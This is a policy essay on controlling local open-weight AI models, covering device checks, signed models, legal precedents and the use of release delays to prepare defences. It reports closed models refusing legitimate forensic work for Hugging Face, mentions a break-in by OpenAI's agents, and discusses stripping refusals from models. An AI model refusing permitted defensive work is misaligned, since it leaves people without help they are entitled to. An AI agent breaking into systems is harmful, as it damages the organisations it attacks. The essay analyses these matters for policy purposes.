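On-device checking is the first serious proposal that could affect what a local model produces. Software that examines every image before it reaches the screen can check images generated on the same machine as well as those from websites. But a newly generated image isn't on any list of fingerprints, so the software would need a classifier, which usually makes more errors than fingerprint matching.

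### Four places to put a check on a local model

A check could sit in the program that runs the model, in the operating system, in the rules for which models may run, or in the chip.

| Design | What it could detect | Who could switch it off | What exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter in the app | Harmful prompts and answers | The app's maker, and on most PCs the user | Filters that developers can add voluntarily |
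| Check in the operating system | Images before display, and in principle text | The system's maker, or an owner who can replace the system | Nudity checks on phones |
| Device that runs only signed models | An unapproved or altered model | Whoever holds the signing keys | Signed apps, but no consumer device limited to signed models |
| Chip that attests what it runs | Which software or model the device has loaded | The chip's maker, or a user who doesn't connect | Attestation of the operating system, but not of local models |

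A filter in the app has the most information to work with, because it can read the whole conversation. A small filter also fits on almost any phone, and if it only blocks answers, no data needs to leave the device. But users can remove it, so it best suits a homework helper or a company's internal assistant, where the person choosing the app wants the filter to work.

An operating system can apply one check to every app, so users can't avoid it by switching apps. But this means that software outside the user's control examines private material, including material in apps designed to keep it secret. Blocking is much less intrusive than reporting, because a false alarm then stops the user from using a picture instead of bringing a visit from the police. People can still object to who decides what the check looks for, however, and a later update could turn blocking into reporting.

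A device that runs only signed models would check the model, not the conversation. An approved organisation would compute a fingerprint of the weights and sign it with a secret key. Before loading a model, the device would recompute the fingerprint and verify the signature with the matching public key. Changing even one bit of the weights changes the fingerprint, so the device would reject a copy whose refusals someone had removed. It would also reject harmless adaptations and new compressed versions until an approved organisation signed them.

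Signing would therefore reveal nothing about a person's prompts but would take away much of their freedom to run software. An authority that spent an hour checking each of the two million models on Hugging Face would need about 1,100 person-years, so it would probably approve only large companies' products. A government could use the same power to block models that discuss things it dislikes. A signed model could still write a scam email, because the signature covers the file and not how it is used.

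Attestation lets a chip prove to someone else what software a device is running. The chip takes a fingerprint of the software as it starts and signs the fingerprint with a key the manufacturer built in. Some banking apps already use this to refuse phones with a modified operating system, and some online games require it on PCs. Extending it to the weights of a local model would need new hardware and software, and so would adapting chip controls designed for data centres to home devices.

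Attestation gives the party requesting it power only if the user wants something from them. A bank can refuse to open an account, and a game company can refuse to let a player in. Someone running a model offline needs nothing from anyone, so no one can make them provide proof. A chip licence that expires, as in the design Gomes prefers, would close this gap, but then the owners of ordinary computers would need permission to keep using them. Regular reports could also let the recipient track a particular device over time.

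### Phones are easier to govern than PCs

An iPhone checks Apple's signature on the operating system every time it starts, and runs only apps whose signatures Apple can revoke. Android phones are more open, but most people get their apps from Google's store. The British government could therefore negotiate for three months with just two companies and expect their updates to reach nearly every phone in the country, including old ones.

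PCs are less restricted than phones. Their owners can install programs from anywhere, write their own, replace the operating system or build the machine from parts. Microsoft and Apple could add an image check to Windows and macOS, and most people would leave it on, but someone determined to misuse a model could choose a system without it. A government could prevent this only by requiring PCs to be locked as tightly as phones, which would affect every programmer, researcher and small software company.

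Phone checks are of limited use for controlling local AI, because phones run weaker models than gaming PCs do. A phone check would have no effect on a 27-billion-parameter model that writes exploits on a PC's graphics card. It is better suited to fake sexual images, since some of the models that make them already run on phones. Phones will run better text models as these shrink, but PCs will still run more capable ones.

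### Why text is harder than known images

When software matches a known abuse image, a person has already confirmed that the image is illegal. Possessing it is a crime in many countries, whatever the owner's reasons. Text can rarely be judged without knowing its purpose, because a fraudster and an honest company may ask a model for the same payment email in the same words.

Abelson and colleagues describe how Europol, the EU's police agency, searched messages for about 5,000 words connected with drugs and guns. They write that running such a list on everyone's phones would flag hunters, gun collectors and writers. A modern classifier handles context far better than a word list, but it still can't detect intentions that the user hasn't written down.

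A check on the user's device would also have less information than a company's servers do. Spam filters learn from reports by millions of people and compare messages across many accounts, which a check confined to one device can't do. Even a closed developer with access to this kind of information makes many mistakes when its checks are strict, as Claude Fable 5's refusals of ordinary science questions showed.

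False alarms on text would also fall repeatedly on the same people. A check that wrongly flags one prompt in a thousand would flag someone who sends a local model 50 prompts a day about 18 times a year. It would flag a virologist or a crime novelist much more often. Apple's solution, waiting for 30 matches, would make this worse because it would clear people with one unlucky flag and single out the virologist.

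### Who supports device checks, and for what

Support is strongest for blocking sexual images of children. The Internet Watch Foundation's *IWF response to technology notices consultation* encourages client-side scanning to stop people from sharing known abuse images on encrypted services. The children's charities NSPCC and Barnardo's back the British plan for children's phones. So does SafeToNet, which sells blocking software and would gain from a legal requirement. Polling released with the November white paper found that 80% of people would support software on their own devices that blocks abuse material, while 5% were opposed.

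Supporters of the two British plans cite Internet Watch Foundation statistics that lead to different conclusions about whose devices matter most. To justify action on children's phones, the government says that 91% of abuse reports in 2024 contained images that children had taken of themselves. The campaigners for a wider law say that 73% of the material analysed in 2025 was not of this kind and probably came from adults' devices. The two statistics may count different things, since a report can contain many images.

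Big Brother Watch calls protecting children a "noble goal" but objects to identity checks and surveillance software. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer observes in its review *Recent Developments Put Online Service Providers In The Firing Line* (2026) that privacy and free speech are less prominent in the British debate than when Parliament passed the Online Safety Act.

None of these supporters asks for a check on prompts about hacking or biology. The case is better for checks that a device's owner chooses. Sokhansanj proposes "configurable safe computing environments" for local AI, and a school could use something similar to install one approved model with a filter on the laptops it lends out. The pupils would know about the filter, the school could correct any mistakes it made, and nobody else would have to give up control of their computer.

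## What gun files, piracy and encryption teach about controlling downloads

If neither the developer nor the device can stop someone from misusing a local model, a government can still punish whoever publishes, hosts, possesses or uses it. Governments have tried all four on other files, including printable guns, pirated films, encryption software and image generators built to make child abuse imagery. Where researchers have measured the effects, enforcement deterred some users, mostly casual ones, and pushed files off the main sites, but it never made a popular file disappear.

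### Files that print a gun

In May 2013, the Texas company Defense Distributed published files for the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol that anyone with a 3D printer could make. It has no serial number, so police can't trace it. Within days the US State Department told the company to take the files down, saying that posting them online might be exporting weapons designs without a licence. By then people had downloaded them more than 100,000 times, and copies were on file-sharing sites.

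The company sued in 2015. Three years later the government settled and agreed to let it publish, but a group of states sued and a judge in Seattle blocked the release the day before it was due. The government later moved responsibility for such files to the Commerce Department, which requires a licence to post printer-ready files online.

New Jersey also acted on its own. In July 2018 its attorney general ordered Defense Distributed to stop publishing gun files for use by the state's residents (Judge Krause, 2026, *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*). The company took the files off its website and mailed them to customers on USB drives instead. That November the legislature made it a crime to give an unlicensed person in New Jersey digital instructions that "may be used to program a three-dimensional printer" to make a gun or a gun part. It also made it a crime to print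 a gun without a manufacturer's licence. The company put the files back online in 2020, but now screens visitors and turns away New Jersey residents who have no federal firearms licence.

The law therefore changed the behavior of a company with a known address and something to lose, but it could do little about the copies other people already had. A similar law on model weights would probably influence Alibaba or Google but have little effect on the many people who re-upload those companies' models.

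Most untraceable guns are assembled from kits of nearly finished parts rather than printed. American police sent 1,629 suspected home-made guns for federal tracing in 2017 and 19,273 in 2021. A 2022 federal rule, which the Supreme Court upheld in 2025, requires sellers to put serial numbers on many of these kits and run background checks on buyers. Printed guns are still a small share, but Everytown for Gun Safety, a campaign group that supported New Jersey in court, counted more than 300 recovered in 20 cities in 2024, up from about 30 in 2020. Better recording by police may explain part of the rise, and nobody knows how many printed guns would have been recovered without the bans.

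Most of the prosecutions that reach the news are over guns rather than files. One exception came close to punishing people for a drawing: in 2023 a Florida jury convicted two men over metal cards etched with the outline of a part that makes a rifle fire automatically.

Legislators in California, New York and Washington introduced bills in early 2026 that would require 3D printers to detect and block gun parts. Owners can replace the software on many printers, which would let them get around such a rule. A requirement that PCs run only approved AI models would have the same weakness. Detection is also difficult because a printer can check only a part's shape, and a gun part can look like an ordinary bracket.

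### How the United States stopped controlling published encryption

In the early 1990s the United States treated strong encryption software as a weapon and required a licence to export it, including by posting it online. The rules were easy to get around. In 1995 MIT Press printed the source code of PGP, a program for encrypting email, as a book, because the government did not restrict the export of books. Readers abroad could scan the pages and rebuild the program.

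Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption algorithm, challenged the licence rule in court. An appeals panel ruled for him in 1999. In January 2000 the government dropped most limits on publishing encryption source code, usually requiring only a notice, and the court never reheard the case.

Bernstein's lawsuit was only part of the reason the United States relaxed its export controls on encryption. American software companies were also losing foreign sales, and online shopping and banking depended on strong encryption. Open-weight models have similar commercial supporters, as the July 2026 letter showed. But encryption mainly protects the people who use it, so releasing it made most computers safer. A model that writes exploits helps attackers as well as defenders, so encryption is a weaker precedent than advocates of open weights might hope.

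### Whether model weights are speech

Publishers of dangerous code often argue that the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects code as speech. Krause compares her court's answer to this argument with three earlier answers.

| Case | File | Does the First Amendment apply? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bernstein, 1999 | Encryption source code | Yes, because cryptographers use it to exchange ideas | The court withdrew its opinion after agreeing to rehear the case |
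| Junger, 2000 | Encryption source code | Yes, to all source code | A lower court had to reconsider the rules |
| Corley, 2001 | Program that unlocks DVDs | Yes, when programmers share it with each other | The ban stood, because it targeted what the program does |
| Defense Distributed, 2026 | Gun files | Only if the publisher shows that this use of the code expresses something | The company lost |

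The judges in Junger compared source code to a musical score, which few people can read but musicians use to communicate. Krause rejects the comparison because a score can't carry out a task by itself. She borrows the legal scholar Orin Kerr's counterexample that robbing a bank may be the best way to teach bank robbery but isn't protected speech.

Her court therefore told judges to look at the facts of each case, including what kind of code it is, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, what the code is for and what, if anything, it communicates. Defense Distributed had listed its file types without explaining what they express, and it turned down a chance to add more. The court did not decide whether gun files are speech.

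Model weights would do badly on several of these questions. A developer's training software calculates them, nobody can understand them by reading them, and almost everyone who downloads them wants to run them. PGP's source code fitted in a book that programmers could follow, whereas Qwen3.8-27B would fill nine million pages if printed at one character per 4-bit number and 3,000 characters per page.

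But researchers also publish weights, as scientists share data, so that others can check their results. The same file might count as speech when one laboratory sends it to another and as a product when an app downloads it for a customer.

Even if courts treat weights as speech, governments could still regulate them. The court in Corley applied "intermediate scrutiny", which broadly means that a law must serve an important public interest without restricting much more speech than necessary. A law against publishing models that pass a defined test of hacking ability would have a better chance under that standard than a ban on all open weights. Requiring developers to get approval before publishing would be legally riskier, because it resembles the licence that Bernstein challenged, and American courts are especially suspicious of requiring permission to speak. Mandatory tests before release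 could face the same objection.

Commentators read the 2026 ruling in opposite ways. Gun-control advocates, in New York Law Journal's *In Groundbreaking Decision, Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution* (2026), treat it as confirmation that states may restrict gun files. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) argues that it improved technology companies' chances of claiming protection for their code. Both readings have some support, because the court accepted that code can be speech but required the publisher to show that a particular file is.

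The ruling may not be final. In April, the court refused to rehear the case (Knapp, 2026, *Third Circuit won't revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*). In August, Defense Distributed and Second Amendment Foundation (2026) asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers "communicative computer code without more". The justices had not yet agreed to take the case, according to Josh C in *Defense Distributed Takes New Jersey 3D-Printing Case to Supreme Court*. If they took it and ruled that such code is covered, laws on model weights would face closer review if the justices also considered a list of numbers communicative.

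### What worked against piracy

Copyright owners have tried to control files for more than 25 years, and economists have measured the effects of several of their methods. Napster, a music-sharing service, kept a central index of its users' songs, so a court could stop it by ordering one company to act. It shut down in 2001, and its users moved to programs such as Grokster, which had no central index.

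The Supreme Court ruled against Grokster in 2005 because the company had encouraged people to infringe copyright. The justices left in place an older rule that protects the makers of products with substantial lawful uses, such as video recorders. By analogy, a developer that advertised a model as a tool for breaking into computers would face liability, while one that sold the same model as a programming assistant probably would not.

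Later efforts concentrated on hosts and internet providers. A 1998 US law protects hosts from liability if they promptly remove infringing files when copyright owners complain. Imke Reimers found in *Can Private Copyright Protection Be Effective?* (2016) that a service that located pirated books and had them removed raised sales of the e-books it covered by about 14%.

Blocking pirate websites worked only when many were blocked at once. When British internet providers blocked The Pirate Bay in 2012, its users went to other pirate sites, and legal viewing did not rise. In November 2014 the providers blocked 53 sites. *Website Blocking Revisited* (Danaher, Smith and Telang, 2016) found that visits to the blocked sites fell by 90%, total piracy by affected users fell by 22%, and their visits to paid streaming sites rose by 6%.

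The threat of punishment briefly deterred file sharing in Sweden. In 2009 the country made it easier for copyright owners to identify people who shared files. *Piracy and Music Sales* (2014), by Adrian Adermon and Che-Yuan Liang, found that Swedish internet traffic fell by 16%, but that the effect had almost vanished after six months, probably because the authorities rarely enforced the law.

Legal alternatives can also reduce piracy. When the television network NBC took its programmes off Apple's iTunes store in late 2007, piracy of those programmes rose by 11.4%, according to *Converting Pirates Without Cannibalizing Purchasers* (2010), by Danaher and three colleagues. This supports part of Gomes' argument, that restrictions work better when people also have a supervised service to use. A security professional who can get a capable hosted model after an identity check has less reason to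 look for an unrestricted one, but someone who wants a model for theft has no legal alternative to switch to.

A film studio benefits if piracy falls by a fifth. The same reduction would also help against fraud, where damage grows with the number of attempts. It would offer little reassurance about a pandemic, because a single successful attack could start one.

### Image generators built for child abuse

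The UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* applies more directly to AI than any of these precedents. It criminalises making, adapting, possessing or supplying a "thing" for creating child sexual abuse images. "Thing" includes programs, electronic information and services, so the offence can cover a whole model, a small add-on file that changes what a model draws, or a website that runs a model. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

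The offence covers only a generator "made or adapted for use for creating, or facilitating the creation of, CSA images". This excludes an ordinary image model, even if someone could use it to make such images, but includes a copy that an offender has trained on photographs of abuse. A general model altered to stop refusing sexual requests is harder to classify, because people might make that change to generate legal images of adults.

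The Act also protects people who come across such files innocently. Someone charged with possession has a defence if they prove that they neither knew nor had reason to suspect what the file was, or that they received it without asking for it and didn't keep it for long. A company that stores a user's file commits no offence if it didn't know what the file was and removed it promptly on finding out. The copyright rule for hosts is similar.

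Safety testers could easily break such a law, since they may need a generator to study it. The government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* describes a separate power for ministers to let approved organisations possess generators for testing. It also explains that the Act extends an existing ban on possessing "paedophile manuals" to cover AI-generated images, so Britain had already outlawed possessing some dangerous information.

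It's unclear whether the offence has taken effect. The Act became law on April 29, 2026, but most of it takes effect only on dates chosen by ministers. DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a law firm's note for police forces, reports that only some provisions started on June 29. In late August, the official text still listed the generator offence as not in force. In October, Pandey described adapting a model for this purpose as already illegal, but quoted a government spokesperson who said "we are going further by banning" such models.

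The Act is more lenient about tools that make fake intimate images. Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* bans making or supplying them, and the government's summary of the Act doesn't mention possession. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gave police guidance on these offences in October. Someone who only possesses such a tool therefore doesn't appear to commit an offence under section 99, although sharing the images it makes can be a crime under other laws.

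### The same laws applied to a general-purpose model

Suppose a company plans to publish a 30-billion-parameter model that runs on a gaming card. The model writes good business software and can also break into computers through known flaws. The effect of a ban would depend heavily on whether legislators copied New Jersey's wording or Britain's.

| File | New Jersey's "may be used" | Britain's "made or adapted for use" |
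|---|---|---|
| Gun file ready to print | Covered | Covered |
| The general-purpose model | Covered | Not covered |
| The same model with its refusals removed | Covered | Unclear |
| A copy trained further to attack banks | Covered | Covered |
| A program that companies use to test their own security | Covered | Usually not covered |

New Jersey's wording works for gun files because it applies to a narrow kind of file. Defense Distributed argued that "may be used" was too vague, and Krause answered that the law covers only digital models that can program a printer to make a gun or its parts. A language model's functions aren't limited in this way. A hacking law that said "may be used" would outlaw nearly every good programming model, while one with Britain's wording would not cover the most capable general models.

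A ban on publishing would therefore need a different trigger, such as a score on a standard hacking test. Even then, it would do little to keep out models from a foreign developer with no business in the country, because residents could download the weights from abroad, as people did with the Liberator files.

Rules for hosting sites would be better suited to altered copies advertised for criminal use than to the original model. The results on piracy suggest that several large sites would have to act together. Removing the original from every major site would also deprive businesses and researchers who use it legally.

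Making it a crime to possess a model like gpt-oss-120B would punish mostly innocent people. If one in 10,000 of its roughly three million monthly downloads were for a crime, the law would cover about 300 criminal downloads a month and nearly three million legitimate ones. Police would also usually find the model only after they had another reason to search the computer. These objections are weaker for a generator built to make abuse images, because few people have an innocent reason to keep one, and a possession charge could help when an offender has deleted the images.

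Using the model to break into a computer is already a crime in most countries. Britain's Computer Misuse Act also covers anyone who makes, adapts or supplies a program intending it to help with such a crime, or supplies one believing it is likely to. Security companies worried that this last part would make their testing tools illegal, but under their guidance, prosecutors should consider whether a tool exists mainly for crime. The developer of a general-purpose model would probably be safe under that guidance, but someone who sold the copy trained to attack banks would not.

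Punishing misuse leaves lawful owners alone and doesn't require defining a dangerous model. But it works only after an attack, and only if police can identify the attacker and a court can try them, so it does little to deter a state-backed hacker abroad.

Together, the precedents support a ban on making, supplying and possessing models built or altered for a crime, and a duty on hosting sites to remove them. For unaltered general-purpose models, legislators would do better to focus on testing before publication and punishing misuse afterwards.

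### Where the comparisons break down

Someone who downloads a gun file still has to produce a working gun, which takes a printer, hours of work, ammunition and usually some metal parts. Police can find the finished gun, so a law against untraceable guns lets them act even after they have lost control of the files. A biological attack has a similar physical stage but a network intrusion doesn't, so gun-file laws may make intrusion look easier to control than it would be.

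Files also lose their value at different speeds. A film earns much of its money soon after release, so delaying pirated copies by even a few weeks helps the studio. The Liberator files still produce the same pistol as in 2013. A local model falls in between. Software makers keep fixing the flaws it can exploit, but its owner can train it further or give it descriptions of new flaws.

Harm from models is also unevenly spread among their users. Suppose, with invented numbers, that nine misusers in ten are casual and a ban deters half of them. The number of misusers then falls by 45%. But if the determined tenth cause 80% of the damage and aren't deterred, the damage falls by only 10%. The same ban could therefore be worthwhile against one harm and nearly useless against another. Fake sexual images often come from people with little skill who use whatever tool is easy to find, so making the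 tools harder to find should prevent a good deal of harm. It would do little to stop a professional hacking group, which will keep its own copy of the weights.

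## Using the delay to prepare defences

Device checks and laws won't keep a published model away from everyone who wants to misuse it. But a dangerous ability usually appears in a closed model months before it reaches a home computer, so defenders get some warning. In 2026 they had about four months before an open-weight model matched Claude Mythos Preview at writing exploits. Some large companies used that time to fix hundreds of flaws in their own software, but most flaws reported to open-source projects stayed unpatched. Defences against engineered diseases can take years to develop.

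### Why the biggest spenders usually meet a danger first

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why abilities spread even when their developers keep them secret. They write the performance of a model as:

performance = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(spending on training))

Here *f*ₕ converts dollars into arithmetic operations and *f*ₐ converts operations into performance. Both improve every year as chips get cheaper and training methods get better. The "access effect" is that a fixed level of performance costs less over time, so more groups can afford it. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The "performance effect" is that the same spending buys more performance each year, so the biggest spenders gain abilities that nobody had before.

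Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that the computation a dollar buys doubles about every two years, and that better methods halve the computation a language model needs every 10 to 25 months. Together, these trends would halve the cost of a given ability every 7 to 12 months. A company that spends 100 times as much as a rival would be four to seven years ahead.

Local models have caught up with frontier models in 5 to 15 months, because their users don't have to train anything. Pilz and colleagues note that a leading developer can remove the barrier of training costs by publishing its model's weights, and distillation lowers that barrier too. The access effect therefore reaches home computers much faster than training costs alone would suggest.

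The model still implies that the companies that spend the most will usually discover dangerous abilities first. Pilz and colleagues want governments to make these companies report them, so that defenders can prepare before the abilities spread. However, Heim and Pilz note in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, a summary of the paper, that some specialised biology models need little computation, so a small laboratory could be the first to build a dangerous one.

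### Adaptation buffers

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, calls the time between an AI ability's discovery and its spread an "adaptation buffer". In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she distinguishes two policy aims. A government can follow the most advanced systems by watching a few very large computing clusters. But to keep a fixed ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, away from criminals, it has to watch more and more people as that ability gets cheaper.

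The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* notes that countries could enforce limits on nuclear weapons partly because the weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. Toner imagines what would have happened if a bomb had needed less uranium every year. Ordinary soil contains traces of it, so inspectors would eventually have had to watch anyone who owned enough land.

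She sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can hold back open releases for a limited time, and researchers can get better at predicting which abilities are coming. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi et al., 2024) divides what defenders can do in the meantime into three steps. The table applies these steps to two threats, mostly using Toner's suggestions.

| Step | Hacking | Engineered disease |
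|---|---|---|
| Avoid: make harmful use less likely | Prosecute attackers | Screen orders for DNA |
| Defend: stop an attempt from causing harm | Patch software, build better defensive tools | Develop vaccines that work against many strains |
| Remedy: limit the damage afterwards | Plan how to restore essential services | Detect outbreaks early, stockpile masks, speed up vaccine production |

Toner doesn't claim expertise in either field, and she warns that the buffer may be too short. A new technique could suddenly make models that people already have much better at hacking. Something close to this happened when Z.ai trained GLM-5.2 further to make GLM-5.3.

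### What Project Glasswing found and fixed

Anthropic deliberately created a buffer of this kind on April 7, 2026, when it announced Project Glasswing. It gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software and withheld it from the public. The Cloud Security Alliance reports that about 150 more organisations, in over 15 countries, joined later.

The partners that fixed their own code made quick progress. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update (May 2026), Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious.

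Anthropic also used the model to search more than 1,000 open-source projects, and there the work after discovery was much slower. Someone has to reproduce each suspected flaw, check that nobody has already fixed it and write a report. The project's maintainers, who are often volunteers, then have to write a patch. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) records the number of reports and patches in May, and Anthropic's dashboard (Anthropic, 2026) gives the figures for November.

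| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |

Between these dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. Reported flaws without a known patch tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. At that pace, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the backlog even if no new reports arrived.

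The backlog overstates the danger somewhat. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an independent check, so some may be false alarms. The backlog may also include flaws that maintainers have patched without an announcement. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) compared severity ratings for flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had assessed. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers.

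Anthropic said in May that a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average. But that average presumably covers only flaws already patched, so it is a poor guide to how long the rest will take.

Outsiders also disagree about how far to trust the data. Garrity, whose employer sells information about vulnerabilities, found that the dashboard reported 421 patches while Anthropic's detailed ledger listed 202. The security expert Bruce Schneier thinks there is "something fishy" about the figures and criticises the company for withholding details (Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*). Anthropic has a good reason to withhold some of them, since describing an unpatched flaw helps attackers. The industry customarily waits 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch, before publishing details. In the meantime, Anthropic publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding,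 which will let others check the details once it releases them.

### Whether four months was enough

The delay ended in August, about four months after Glasswing began, when Z.ai released GLM-5.3. That was long enough for a company like Mozilla to find and fix hundreds of flaws, but too short for most open-source projects. In early November, seven in eight of the flaws Anthropic had reported still had no known patch.

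These flaws matter only if attackers can find them too. Garrity counted 18 that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, which shows that people working separately can find the same flaws. Attackers with GLM-5.3 could therefore find some of the flaws that are still unpatched.

A patch also takes time to reach the machines that need it. GitLab's *PHP2Shell* (2026) describes how the fix for the PHP flaws spread after the language's developers published it on October 21. A day later, most major versions of Linux had a corrected package, but Red Hat still had none for one supported version and planned none for several retired ones. Many companies run PHP inside containers, which bundle a program with everything it needs, and they had to rebuild each one. Companies that used a ready-made WordPress container had to wait for its maintainers to update it first.

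Even people who upgrade promptly can leave the flaw in place. The developers of Alpine Linux upgraded GitLab on their server, but the flaw was in the Ruby software that GitLab runs on. They discovered this when they rebuilt the server after an attempted break-in, according to The Hacker News' *Attacker Tried to Exploit Alpine Linux's GitLab via CVSS 10.0 Flaw* (2026). Hacktron dates the fix to October 12 and the attack to October 20 and 21, so the developers had about eight days to apply the fix.

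Late patches still help against attackers who depend on a home computer, because local models will probably take at least a few months longer than GLM-5.3 did to match Mythos Preview.

### When safeguards blocked the defenders

A restriction can also slow down the people it is meant to help. This happened when Hugging Face investigated the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents. Its staff had to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded actions and work out which passwords and keys the attackers had reached. Closed models refused to help because the records contained real attack commands and code. CBS News names Claude Opus and Fable among them, although Hugging Face didn't identify the providers.

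Hugging Face also avoided sending sensitive records to another company by switching to GLM-5.2 on its own machines. GLM-5.2 was months behind the best closed models, but the investigators needed a model that was good enough and would do the work.

Providers can lift some safeguards for approved security professionals, as Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program does. But a company under attack has little time to apply, so it needs approval or a model of its own beforehand. Hugging Face recommends that hosted services keep their safeguards and that defenders prepare a self-hosted model as a fallback. A small organisation that can't afford servers for GLM-5.2 would have to use a local model, which might not be capable enough.

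### Who has to wait when a developer withholds a model

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, builds a mathematical model of a laboratory's decision to withhold or publish an AI system that is useful for both attack and defence. While the laboratory withholds the system, well-funded attackers and ordinary defenders look for substitutes. Attackers might steal the weights, distil the system or wait for a foreign developer to publish something similar.

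Attackers find a substitute at a rate λ_S per year and defenders at a rate λ_D, so their average waits are 1/λ_S and 1/λ_D years. Withholding gives attackers more time with the ability than defenders exactly when λ_S > λ_D. If the laboratory publishes the model immediately, the expected gain for each group at time *t*, compared with withholding it, is:

gain from publishing = *q* × e^(−λ*t*)

The variable *q* is how useful the model is to that group, and e^(−λ*t*) is the chance that a member of the group would still have no substitute.

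In Commey's main example, attackers find substitutes for the withheld model at a rate (λ_S) of 0.95 per year and defenders at a rate (λ_D) of 0.70, so attackers wait about 13 months on average and defenders about 17. After a year of withholding, 39% of attackers and 50% of defenders still have no substitute. If the model is equally useful to both, withholding has held back defenders more than attackers. The result reverses if λ_S is 0.2 and λ_D is 1.5, because 82% of attackers and only 22% of defenders are then still waiting after a year.

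This comparison leaves out amateur attackers, who can't steal weights or distil a model. Publishing the weights therefore gives nearly all of them an ability they would otherwise lack. Amateurs matter most for local models, because well-funded attackers can rent servers to run bigger ones. Commey therefore also accounts for misuse by amateurs, the number of defenders who gain access, the benefits of open models for everyone else and the harm from being unable to recall the weights.

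Commey compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing immediately with removable safeguards came out best in 44% of them. Giving selected defenders a head start before publishing was best in 31%, permanent control in 18%, and publishing with minimal restrictions in 7%. These shares depend heavily on the range of assumptions, so they aren't probabilities. With a wider range, permanent control came out best in 32%. Nobody has measured the two rates for any real model, so the calculation is more useful for deciding what to measure than what to publish.

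### Why biology needs more time

OpenAI warned in early 2025 that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. Toner concluded that the buffer, the time to prepare defences before that ability becomes widely available, had already begun. If the ability reaches consumer hardware after the usual lag, most or all of that time may now have passed.

The first Covid-19 vaccines were approved about eleven months after the virus's genome was published, which was exceptionally fast, and most people waited longer for a dose. Unlike a software patch, which costs almost nothing to copy, every dose of a vaccine has to be manufactured and administered. And nobody can prepare a specific vaccine for a pathogen that doesn't exist yet. Pilz and colleagues warn that biotechnology may favour attackers so strongly that even a better AI model wouldn't protect defenders.

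Commey's formula shows why this strengthens the case for withholding. At the rates in the main example, publishing a model adds more to attackers than to defenders after a year if the model is less than 78% as useful to defenders as to attackers. A model that finds software flaws is probably above that threshold, since defenders can fix whatever it finds. A model that helps people make pathogens may well be below it, although vaccine researchers could also learn something from the model. Pilz and colleagues accept that governments may have to restrict such abilities entirely, but governments can do this for a local model only before someone publishes its weights.

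A patch removes a single flaw, and the next model may find others, but a stockpile of masks or a good system for detecting outbreaks helps against many pathogens, whether natural or engineered. These defences against disease are therefore worth building even if they are finished after the buffer ends.

### How long a delay has to be

A delay is useful if it is longer than the time defenders need to finish their work. Commey gives a formula for the chance that a selected defender has protection in place before attackers get a substitute and before the planned public release. If there is no planned release, it simplifies to:

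chance of being ready first = attackers' average wait ÷ (attackers' average wait + defenders' average time)

The table compares four defences. The first column of results uses the lag for large open-weight models on AISI's short hacking tasks, and the second uses the longest estimate of the general local lag.

| Defence | Average time assumed | Attackers wait 4 months | Attackers wait 15 months |
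|---|---|---|---|
| Patching a serious flaw | 2 weeks | 90% | 97% |
| Getting a patch onto users' machines | 3 months | 57% | 83% |
| Phasing in DNA screening | 11 months | 27% | 58% |
| Developing a broad-spectrum antiviral drug | 5 years | 6% | 20% |

Two weeks is Anthropic's average, eleven months is the length of the US phase-in, and the other two times are illustrative. The formula assumes that each side's chance of succeeding on any given day stays the same, however long it has been trying. This makes outcomes more variable than they would be on a fixed schedule. Even so, the formula shows that defenders have only an even chance of finishing first when the average delay is as long as the average repair.

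The result depends only on the ratio of the two times, so halving the time needed for a defence helps as much as doubling the delay. Governments have few ways to lengthen a four-month lag, but they can pay open-source maintainers, require faster updates to essential systems and start work on vaccines before a model makes them urgent. Anthropic seems to have reached a similar conclusion about software. *Expanding Project Glasswing* says the company will gradually shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them and getting the patches installed.
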